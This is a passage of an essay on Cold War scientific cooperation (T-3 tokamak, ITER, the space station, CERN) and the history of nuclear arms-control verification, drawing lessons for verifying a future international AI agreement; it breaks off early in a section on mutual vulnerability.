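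Four scientists and a technician took five tonnes of equipment to the Kurchatov Institute in the spring of 1969. They had to open the tokamak's ring to fit windows for the laser, set up vibration-free optical benches, and align the beam. Their hosts grew impatient. By early August the team had fired the laser into 88 bursts of plasma and measured temperatures mostly around 10 million degrees. Princeton immediately decided to convert its machine into a tokamak, and the converted machine matched the Soviet results six months later.

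The visit carried some security risk. The Kurchatov Institute had begun as the home of the Soviet atomic bomb project, and team member Mike Forrest remembered that most of the equipment looked crude but that an occasional piece was quite sophisticated: "military we thought". Forrest also recalled in *Mission to Moscow*, an account by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, that the trip needed clearance at the top level. But the hosts could choose the building and the machine, and the visitors could answer their question without seeing anything else. Chuyanov went to Culham in exchange.

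This mission is the closest big science has come to joint verification. Scientists from one Cold War bloc brought their own instruments into a laboratory of the other and confirmed a claim that the hosts could not establish on their word alone. But the mission was much easier than checking an AI agreement would be. Artsimovich wanted to prove that something had happened in one known machine, whereas a state that has promised to declare any large model it trains has to show that it has not trained an undeclared one anywhere on its territory. Wrong figures for T-3 would also have caused embarrassment rather than a shift in military power.

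### From the Geneva summit to ITER

By the 1970s fusion research no longer needed secrecy, and governments had begun to use it for diplomacy. In 1973 US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to cooperate on fusion to ease tension, according to an ITER article marking the fortieth anniversary of the Geneva summit. The project that followed, INTOR, brought national teams to Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the design stage.

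*Evgeny Velikhov* (Petrov, 2015), an interview with the physicist who had run the Soviet fusion programme since 1973, describes how the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged relations. From 1982 Western governments tried to negotiate a fusion project without Moscow, but those talks stalled. In 1985 Velikhov took the idea to Gorbachev, who was about to visit Paris, and the French president, François Mitterrand, took it up at once. The US departments of state and energy were in favour. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his deputy Richard Perle were firmly against, and Velikhov recalled the Pentagon asking, "What do we need your nuclear fusion for?"

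Fusion was the last of the 13 points in the joint statement that ITER reproduces. The statement also included the declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". ITER's anniversary article describes the project as a perfect "object" for two leaders who wanted to show they were looking for a way out of the Cold War. Their security motive was indirect, since a fusion reactor would not limit anyone's weapons.

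Money was a more direct motive. Chuyanov explains that larger tokamaks hold heat better, so no one could build a small, cheap model to test the idea. In *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Evroux (2026) puts the cost of building ITER at between €18 billion and €22 billion. The European Union pays 45.5 per cent and each of the other six members pays 9.1 per cent. Even this motive did not guarantee commitment. The United States left the project at the end of the 1990s, while Europe, Japan and Russia carried on, but returned in time to sign the final agreement in 2006.

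ITER also leaves out the kind of fusion research that is most useful for weapons. ITER holds plasma in magnetic fields, but physicists can also crush a small pellet of fuel with lasers, which briefly reproduces conditions inside a thermonuclear explosion. The US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads runs a large programme of this type. Evroux reports that in 2025 the federal government spent the equivalent of €589 million on this laser programme and €681 million on its civilian fusion science programme, of which 21 per cent went to ITER. The United States therefore spent about four times as much on the laser programme as on its contribution to ITER, which it shares with Russia and China.

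### Russia's entry into the space station

The space station was much more closely tied to security. Rockets that carry crews into orbit have a lot in common with those that carry warheads. The two Russian companies with the most to gain from a joint station, Energia and Khrunichev, also built military spacecraft and missile parts.

The station began as a way to compete with the Soviet Union. According to Pike's *Russian American Space Cooperation*, an essay written around the time Russia joined, the Reagan administration conceived the earlier American design, Space Station Freedom, to demonstrate the superiority and solidarity of the Western alliance. When the Cold War ended, Freedom lost its purpose and much of its support in Congress.

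Fear of exposing sensitive technology limited US cooperation with Moscow until the Soviet Union's last months. In 1991 the Soviet Union proposed that an American space shuttle dock with its station, Mir. Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, record that the United States refused because defence, state and commerce officials worried about technology transfer and national security. Less than a year later, in June 1992, the United States and Russia agreed to the docking. The shuttle and Mir contained much the same secrets as before, but the Soviet Union no longer existed. How much a government will reveal evidently depends on what it expects its partner to do with the information.

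In 1993 the Clinton administration went further and considered merging the American and Russian space station programmes. One obstacle was a Russian company's contract with India's space agency. The company, Glavkosmos, had agreed to supply two rocket engines that burn very cold fuel, and the technology to make more. The US government regarded the sale as a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export rules meant to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Russia was not yet a party to the regime and argued that the engines were unsuitable for weapons. Pike also doubted that they had much military value.

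Logsdon and Millar describe the bargaining that followed. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly suggested that the United States compensate Russia for the lost revenue. The Americans replied that a place in the station and access to the commercial satellite launch market were incentive enough. They also threatened sanctions against more Russian organisations, with a deadline of 15 July. On that day Russia agreed to follow the export rules and cancel the technology transfer, although it would still deliver the engines. The next day the two space agencies agreed to study a larger Russian role. In September the governments signed a memorandum on missile exports together with the plan for a joint station, and in December the existing partners formally invited Russia to join.

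The terms of Russia's entry therefore included a security aim. The settlement over India also shows that Washington could tolerate the delivery of finished engines, but not of the knowledge needed to make them. The station followed a similar pattern. The partners mostly built their own modules and joined them in orbit, so each had to know how the others' modules would connect and behave, but not how to manufacture everything inside them.

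### What the United States gained and feared

American officials worried that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to governments hostile to the United States. In *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that NASA was buying nearly $650 million in goods and services from Russia over four years, by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russia at the time. The office expected the purchases to preserve jobs in the Russian space industry, which would discourage engineers from leaving and help keep Russia within the missile-export rules.

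The best available assessment of whether this worked comes from a workshop of ten specialists that Logsdon and Millar held in December 2000. Several participants thought it had. The Russian space agency had set up its own export-control department, and hardly any of the station's main Russian contractors had been publicly accused of serious export violations. One participant reported a view inside the US government that Russia's aerospace industry had made far fewer improper transfers to countries such as Iran than its nuclear industry had. Others were less impressed. One argued that cooperation reached only a small part of the Russian rocket community, and that the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and widely available.

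NASA paid for the assessment but gave its editors full independence. They acknowledged that nobody had seriously tried to measure the effects. Measuring them would have been difficult because the firms that won station contracts also had more to lose from American sanctions than firms with no Western customers. The contracts and the threat of sanctions worked together from the beginning, so the contractors' good behaviour cannot be credited to the station alone.

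One fear was that Russian specialists might go on doing military work and improve it with what they had learned from the Americans. Another was that American money might keep alive an industry that could one day threaten the United States again. Some participants thought a weak Russia was the greater danger, since its early-warning system was falling apart and a false alarm could lead to a mistaken missile launch. The Office of Technology Assessment worried more about dependence on Russia. NASA had traditionally avoided designs in which a foreign partner could hold up the whole project, but the new station needed Russian modules to arrive on time.

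One fear was that technology would reach China, which was outside the project. A participant described China's Shenzhou spacecraft as clearly an upgrade of the Russian Soyuz and warned that other technology might be moving from Russia to China unnoticed.

### Why China is not a partner

China first sent a person into space in 2003, after Russia had joined the station. By then American attitudes toward China had hardened. Congress had tightened export controls on satellites, and then in 1999 a congressional committee concluded that two American satellite companies had given China information useful for its rockets while investigating failed launches. Chinese officials said in 2007 that they would like to take part in the station, but the partners never invited them.

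In 2011 Congress turned this reluctance into law. Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a clause to a spending act, and Congress has repeated it in later ones. The clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at NASA sites, unless Congress specifically authorises it. Later versions also let NASA go ahead if it consults the Federal Bureau of Investigation and certifies to Congress that the activity creates no risk of passing on technology or information that matters to national or economic security. NASA must also certify that no official whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights violations will take part.

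Each space station partner has its own agreement with NASA, so China could hardly have joined without the kind of bilateral deal the law forbids, even though the law does not mention the station and allows some multilateral projects. China completed its own station in 2022.

The main part of the certification is a strict test of exposure, since it requires that there be no risk at all. Exposure would also explain why the United States works with China at ITER but not in orbit, because rockets are much closer to weapons than tokamaks are. This comparison has weaknesses, since both countries signed the ITER agreement five years before the Wolf Amendment, when relations were better, and the human rights condition has nothing to do with secrets.

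Comparing Russia with China suggests that security exposure alone did not determine America's choice of partners. Russian rocket technology was at least as close to missile technology as China's, yet Washington invited Russia to join the space station. In 1993 it believed that Russian engineers were more dangerous outside the project than inside it, and it wanted Russia's long experience of keeping crews in orbit. China offered no similar gain when the project was taking shape. Pike had hoped that cooperation in space would spread to China and India and give them reasons to limit their missile programmes, but the United States did not offer China such cooperation.

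### Prestige, money and better relations

The premise that big science succeeded because little was at stake is only partly right. Governments used both ITER and the space station for security purposes, and the station's purpose was specific enough to appear in a signed memorandum on missile exports. But the work shared at CERN, at ITER and on the station revealed few military secrets. CERN published everything, ITER left out weapons-related fusion, and the station partners exchanged finished hardware more readily than the knowledge behind it.

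A sceptic could reply that secrets had little effect on the outcomes, which prestige, shared costs and warmer relations explain just as well. There is substantial evidence for each. Several of Logsdon and Millar's participants thought that Russia valued the station mainly as proof that it was still a great power. The heads of the Russian space agency and Energia told NASA in March 1993 that combining the two programmes could save "billions of dollars". The American station badly needed help, since it survived a vote in the House of Representatives that June by only 216 to 215. A year later, after Russia had joined, it won by more than a hundred votes.

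American-Soviet cooperation in space closely followed political relations. An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in 1975, during détente. In 1977 the two sides agreed to study flying a shuttle to a Soviet station, but the plan was dropped as relations worsened over human rights and then Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration let the wider agreement on space lapse. Serious work resumed only when the Cold War was ending. The secrets at risk cannot have varied so closely with diplomatic relations.

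This reply is persuasive about when states cooperated, but less so about what they chose to share. Prestige and high costs would have been equally good reasons to build a joint missile programme or a joint laser-fusion laboratory, and the two superpowers built neither. Better relations and low exposure also affect each other. The reversal over docking with Mir suggests that when relations improve, the same secrets seem less dangerous to share.

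Focusing on three successes also exaggerates how much it helps when a project puts few secrets at risk. Protecting secrets may be necessary for rivals to share a project, but it doesn't give them a reason to pay for one. INTOR revealed no more than ITER did, yet it never progressed beyond meetings. The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, posed as little security risk as CERN, but it attracted little foreign participation, and Congress cancelled it in 1993.

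High stakes helped the station, because the security motive gave Congress a reason to pay for a project it had nearly cancelled. Pike pointed out that the station looked extravagant as science, since the combined budgets of the station and the shuttle that supported it were far larger than that of the National Science Foundation, which funds research across the United States. As a national security programme, human spaceflight looked cheap next to a defence budget more than thirty times as large.

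### After the invasion of Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CERN was the only one of the three projects to break with Russia. If distance from security politics protected cooperation, CERN should have been the safest of the three.

| Project | What Russia contributed | Formal way out | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Scientists, 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, and equipment worth 50 million | A five-year agreement that CERN could decline to renew | Ties ended in November 2024, except with the Dubna institute |
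| ITER | 9.1 per cent of construction, including a large magnet | Russia may leave, but the others cannot expel it | Full member |
| Space station | Modules, propulsion and crew transport | A partner may withdraw at a year's notice | Partner, with joint operations planned through 2030 |

CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 it decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. Physics Today reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the war. Around 90 found posts with European or American institutions and could stay. The other members took over Russia's payments, and CERN's director for research thought that in most cases colleagues had passed on the departing scientists' knowledge.

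The exception is the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, an international organisation with 16 member countries whose own agreement with CERN remained in force. Existing work could continue, but the two could not start new projects or add new people. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments, objected that Russia supplied nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its staff, and that the institute worked with at least 78 Russian institutes sanctioned for seeking military supplies. Supporters of the link wanted to keep one channel open. Sasha Glazov, a physicist originally from Dubna, warned that young Russians who lost access to CERN might put their skills to military use. His argument was very similar to the one for bringing Russia into the space station thirty years earlier.

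CERN's council acted against Russia because of the war in Ukraine, and did not need evidence that Russia had stolen a secret. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow, distinguished the situation from the Cold War, saying "It's a hot war." He supported a boycott of the Dubna research institute if its scientists were helping the war effort.

ITER has taken the opposite course, although fusion now matters more to governments than it did in 1985. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" when he visited the site in September 2026 (ITER, *A key strategic technology for Europe*). In the same week, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) said Brussels faced a dilemma over its reliance on Russian expertise. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, which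 summarises that report, explains that ITER's members cannot expel one another under its rules, and that Russian engineers still work beside Europeans at the reactor.

The members also need one another's parts. Eight months after the invasion, Russia sent France a magnet nine metres wide, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). In a question to the European Commission, *Russia's involvement in ITER*, Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would put the whole project at risk. In December 2026 ITER's deputy head for science, Alain Bécoulet, said the project could not go on without Russia, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). Bécoulet was speaking at a congress in St Petersburg and had reason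 to be polite to his hosts, but critics also complain about the dependence. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) quotes an article saying that ITER has "effectively become a sanctions exception". ITER also added to its Russian ties in June 2026, when its director-general signed an agreement with the Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training (ITER, 2026).

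The space station has also survived. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reported in July that the two countries had planned to wind the station down together in late 2030, although air leaks on board had strained relations. In November they extended their agreement to exchange crew seats, according to Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026). No joint successor is in prospect, although NASA's administrator said the talks had touched on technical standards that each country might use on its own future station.

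Mutual dependence seems to explain these outcomes better than low stakes do. CERN could replace Russia at modest cost when an agreement happened to expire, while ITER and the International Space Station could not. The rules also mattered, since ITER's members have no legal way to remove Russia.

Designers of a joint AI verification body could use both features to make it last, but they would have to be careful with the second. An ITER member that breaks an unrelated promise can still deliver a good magnet. But if an inspectorate cannot expel a member that secretly breaks the AI agreement, that member keeps its place among the inspectors and its knowledge of how they work.

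## Whether high stakes produced nuclear verification

An arms treaty has to allow for a partner that intends to cheat. The view that danger makes verification possible rests mainly on the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) takes nuclear arms control as its model partly because it is the longest record of rival superpowers building verification "under high-stakes conditions".

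The treaties show that high stakes do not rule out verification, but it is harder to establish that high stakes caused it. Both countries had nuclear weapons from 1949, but 38 years passed before they signed a treaty that opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors.

### Rivalries without agreements

Famous treaties are a misleading sample because they come from negotiations that succeeded. Great danger and intrusive inspection occur together in the treaties on nuclear missiles, but a fair test also has to include dangerous rivalries in which the two sides agreed on little or nothing.

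In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly three every four years, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The count is generous, since it includes the Treaty of Versailles, whose arms limits the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany, as well as demilitarised zones and agreements under which states merely report on themselves.

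The most dangerous rivalries did not produce the most agreement. Coe and Vaynman examined the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers during the Cold War, and the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003. The arms races in those settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, and most of that spending was not subject to any agreed limit.

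Fear of inspectors was one obstacle to verification from the start. In 1951 the CIA studied a possible census of both superpowers' armed forces. It concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also reveal more American secrets. Moscow then knew little about American atomic research and would have gained much from inspecting it closely. The CIA therefore recommended limiting the inspections, although it thought only unrestricted ones would force full Soviet disclosure.

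After the 1991 Gulf War, such a dispute between the United States and Iraq ended in invasion. The United States feared that Saddam Hussein would acquire nuclear weapons, and Saddam faced sanctions and air strikes. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once the sanctions ended. Verified disarmament would have left both sides better off. But the places that inspectors most needed to see included the palaces where Saddam lived and the offices of the security service that concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials misread Iraq's refusals to admit inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, but almost all of those refusals concerned these sites.

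Coe and Vaynman believe that intrusive, permanent inspections would have satisfied Washington. The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 casts some doubt on this, because inspectors had returned in November 2002 and entered presidential sites.

### Political change in the rival state

A dangerous rivalry can last for decades without an agreement, so danger alone cannot explain why states reach one in a particular year. Vaynman attributes the timing to political volatility inside the rival state, such as a new leader or public unrest, which makes other governments less sure how that state will behave.

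On the path to agreement that Vaynman calls "risking", a government starts out confident that its rival would cheat. It sees no point in a deal until a change in the rival's leadership gives it a reason to reconsider. The new leader may well be as hostile as the last, so the government will take the chance only with intrusive monitoring. On the path called "hedging", two states start with better relations and trust each other enough to rely on informal restraint. When one of them becomes less predictable, they put the understanding in writing and add light monitoring, such as data exchanges.

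An invented example shows how doubt about whether a rival will cheat can help. Suppose a government gains 1 from a deal if its rival complies, loses 3 if the rival cheats undetected, and breaks even if it catches the rival cheating. If it thinks the rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat, it should sign only if monitoring has more than a 96 per cent chance of detecting it. If a new leader lowers the estimate to 50 per cent, a 67 per cent chance of detection is enough, even though the weapons are just as dangerous.

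Vaynman's 2014 dissertation analyzed agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences.

Volatility is much more common than arms control, however, so at most it creates an opportunity. The Soviet Union changed leaders in November 1982 and again in February 1984 without reaching an agreement on missiles. Vaynman could answer that Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko seemed likely to continue existing policy, and that only Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, left Washington unsure what to expect. This is plausible, but a surprising leader is easier to identify afterwards than to predict.

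### Scoring the verification in 31 agreements

If high stakes produce verification, more dangerous weapons should receive more of it. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this on 31 agreements from a database at Uppsala University. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how deep inspectors' access goes (2.0)
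- whether inspections happen automatically, or a state can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (a lower weight)
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means, such as satellites (a lower weight)

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more than agreements on low-risk ones.

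| Agreement | Year signed | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1991 | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START | 2010 | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | Iran and six powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1992 | Many states | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Many states | 18.82 |
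| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Many states | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Many states | 13.82 |

The average gap fits the second view, but the exceptions are large. START I and the Biological Weapons Convention both concern weapons that could kill millions, but their scores are 40 points apart. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scores above the average for high-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain these outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. They think the American-Soviet treaties scored highest because both sides had equal reason and equal ability to demand access. Agreements among many states had weaker verification even when the weapons were just as dangerous.

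The team chose the weights, and different weights would change the size of the gap. This may not matter much, since the team describes the relationship between risk and verification as mixed under equal weights too.

The Antarctic Treaty's score is harder to defend. The treaty gives observers from its main members the right to enter any station in Antarctica at any time, yet it scores slightly lower than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, partly because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The scores seem to depend more on the number and variety of a treaty's provisions than on what an inspector can see.

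A bigger problem is that the 31 agreements include no failed negotiations. Suppose states hold ten negotiations on very dangerous weapons, insist on strict verification, and reach agreement in only two. They hold another ten on minor weapons, accept loose verification, and reach agreement in eight. The treaties on dangerous weapons would have stricter verification, even though agreement on those weapons was only a quarter as likely. The project behind the database, the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, also covers negotiations, so researchers may eventually be able to include the failures.

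### Missiles in Europe

Comparing two rounds of talks between the same rivals about the same weapons avoids some of these problems. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all across Europe. The United States planned to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared they could hit Moscow within minutes. With so little warning, each side had a reason to fire first in a crisis.

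US-Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983 failed. A second round began in 1985, and on 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

Satellites could count the fixed silos that earlier agreements had covered, but they could miss SS-20 launchers, which were small and could move at night. The United States therefore demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of almost any site connected with missiles. Moscow expected the inspectors to use that access to study its other weapons.

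The Americans would have had to accept the same inspections, and they came to dislike the idea. Soviet inspectors could have learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics in Washington called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because in principle it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. Coe and Vaynman document in their appendix that the CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections altogether. By 1987 the two sides had almost swapped positions. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans wanted to send inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, while Moscow was offering to let them inside.

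The final treaty limited inspections to specified sites instead of allowing them "anywhere". According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), inspectors could visit the missile bases and support facilities that the two sides had named in an accompanying memorandum, and the places where the missiles were destroyed.

American inspectors also permanently monitored the exits of one Soviet factory, at Votkinsk. It had made the banned SS-20 and would continue to make the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages and left the factory in closed canisters, but their second stages had different dimensions. The Americans installed an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to measure the second stage through the canister, so inspectors could identify each missile without seeing how it worked.

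Fujimoto and Benz describe another device, which told the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one.

Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Even these narrow measurements caused friction. Soviet officials later complained that CargoScan's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

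The equipment arrived as Soviet leaders were becoming less afraid of inspections in general. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about forces in Europe, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The political leaders outvoted him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been meant to hide such inadequacies. Egel and Vaynman (2021) add in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that earlier Soviet leaders had also feared that openness would make their own citizens doubt the system.

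The stakes rose somewhat between the two rounds. The first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, which gave Moscow more to gain from a treaty. This gives the second view some support. But the Soviet delegation first responded by walking out, and the treaty took another four years.

The role of inspections in the first failure is also uncertain. Coe and Vaynman date the "anytime, anywhere" demand to that round, but the articles and testimony they cite for it are from 1987 and 1988. In 1983 the two sides were also arguing about whether to count British and French missiles.

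The evidence is better for the second round, when verification was among the last obstacles. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room with a list of unresolved issues, with verification at the top. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Vaynman thinks this doubt probably made the treaty possible, since officials who were certain of Soviet bad faith would not have tried. The doubt also helps explain why the administration insisted on inspectors.

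### Battleships, aircraft and armies

Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on naval, air and land forces but agreed to limit only large warships. The Washington and London naval treaties restricted the ships' size, total tonnage and guns, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

Battleships were the main measure of naval strength, and Britain depended on its navy to protect its trade and empire. Even so, Coe and Vaynman argue, governments could limit battleships because they were easy to watch without anyone's permission. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty considered inspections unnecessary for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought they would readily notice a large one. The naval treaties therefore contained no inspections.

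Aircraft and armies were much harder to count. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, and countries with conscription had trained reserves who could quickly rejoin the army. Inspectors could have helped. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked.

France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused because it wanted to hide that its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low. If inspections revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines through inspections.

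Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little evidence for this, since each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. Cost is a more serious alternative, because battleships were extremely expensive and limiting them saved a lot of money. This would fit the second view, since a large gain from the deal would have made agreement easier. But armies and air forces were expensive too, and the prospect of saving money on them did not persuade Britain to admit inspectors.

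### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks brought the superpowers close to an agreement that included inspectors 24 years before the INF Treaty. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year in August 1960, and the United States suggested 20. Moscow withdrew its proposal in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev revived it in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

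By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. That April it joined Britain in proposing those seven inspections along with seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections. On 15 July he told American and British negotiators that he would allow none, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory.

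The missile crisis gave both leaders a strong motive to agree on something, but it only brought the Soviet offer back to its 1960 level. An American government paper from 1963 suggested that Moscow would not go further because inspectors might find targets for an attack on Soviet forces. In 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors in Antarctica, where they would see none of its military bases.

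American officials had their own reason to hold out. Western governments feared that a treaty with weak controls would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a deeper disagreement in which the United States regarded promises to disarm as empty without adequate controls, while the Soviet Union regarded inspections without disarmament as spying.

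Neither side could derive its number of inspections from science. An American paper from the Eisenhower years, in ICAAD's online archive, rejected any quota based on a "purely political decision" and insisted on scientific facts. Research helped lower the American figure by reducing estimates of how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests. But it did not settle the final number, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

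To see why, suppose that seismometers detected 50 events a year in the Soviet Union that could be either earthquakes or tests. Suppose also that inspectors chose which ones to visit at random and always recognised a test on site. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to calculate the chances of catching at least one secret test.

| Inspections a year | If there is one secret test | If there are five |
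|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |
| 20 | 40% | 93% |

Better instruments would improve the odds of catching a violation by reducing the number of ambiguous events. But a seismologist could not say whether a 28 per cent chance of being caught would deter Khrushchev, or how much harm five secret tests would do.

Gallagher has studied such disputes since her 1990 dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*. The main lesson Daley takes from her history is that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have known detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates. Within that range, governments decide how much risk to tolerate.

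Later definitions of the standard still left officials to decide which violations were significant. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze, an American negotiator in the INF talks, who said that verification was effective if it could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should detect patterns of smaller violations.

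High stakes can push this judgment in either direction, because they raise both the value of an agreement and the harm from a missed violation. Negotiators on AI would face the same choice. Daley asks how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Engineers can estimate what each answer would require, but the negotiators would have to choose one.

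### Would states have accepted inspectors without the danger?

High stakes gave governments a motive to negotiate in all these cases, but did not determine whether they agreed or let inspectors in. Defenders of the second view can fairly reply that none of these comparisons shows that intrusive inspections would have happened if little had been at stake. Letting a rival's officials live beside a missile factory is costly and embarrassing, and a government would be unlikely to do it to limit a weapon it did not fear. High stakes may therefore have been necessary, even though they were not enough. In the Uppsala analysis, the three highest-scoring agreements are treaties on nuclear missiles, and the fourth is a deal meant to keep Iran from building a nuclear bomb.

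This reply is convincing for inspections that expose a lot, but it is weaker as a general rule, because states have also accepted inspectors when the danger was smaller. The Antarctic Treaty allows almost unlimited inspection of a continent with few military secrets. In September 1986, a month after the Politburo overruled Akhromeyev, the Soviet Union agreed at a conference in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe military activities on its territory. That agreement removed no weapons, and it came more than a year before the INF Treaty. From the mid-1980s, Moscow also became more willing to accept chemical weapons inspections. Because the stakes differed across these negotiations, a change in how Soviet leaders viewed secrecy explains the shift better than a sudden increase in danger.

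High stakes are also not always enough to get sensitive sites opened to inspectors. The Iran deal gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but no easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a nuclear weapon, even though both kinds of site mattered to the danger of Iran building one. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to the risk that visits to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets for a future attack.

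Inspections that expose more therefore seem to need a greater danger to justify them. Wan and colleagues expect a similar pattern for AI. They think states could require developers of frontier models to report on their work and could agree on triggers for further checks, but that deep access to AI systems and training data would be much harder to obtain.

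## Mutual vulnerability

By 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles, each could destroy the other's cities even after suffering a surprise attack. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability, a condition in which each side can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can escape the danger by getting ahead. It might explain why some dangerous rivalries led to treaties and others did not.

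Mutual vulnerability could make checks easier to accept in two ways. First, a state that secretly builds a hundred extra missiles gains little if its rival can still retaliate, so it is less tempted to cheat and monitors don't need to catch as much. In the worked example from Coe and Vaynman's model, when the gain from arming falls from 3 to 2, the required chance of detection falls from 16 per cent to 5 per cent. Second, many secrets matter less, because knowing how a rival's missiles work does not protect anyone from them. The missiles' location is an exception, because inspectors who learn it could help their own government destroy the missiles before launch, which would end the mutual vulnerability.

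### Conditions that resemble it

High stakes can be one-sided. In August 1945 Japan was open to atomic attack and could not reply in kind.

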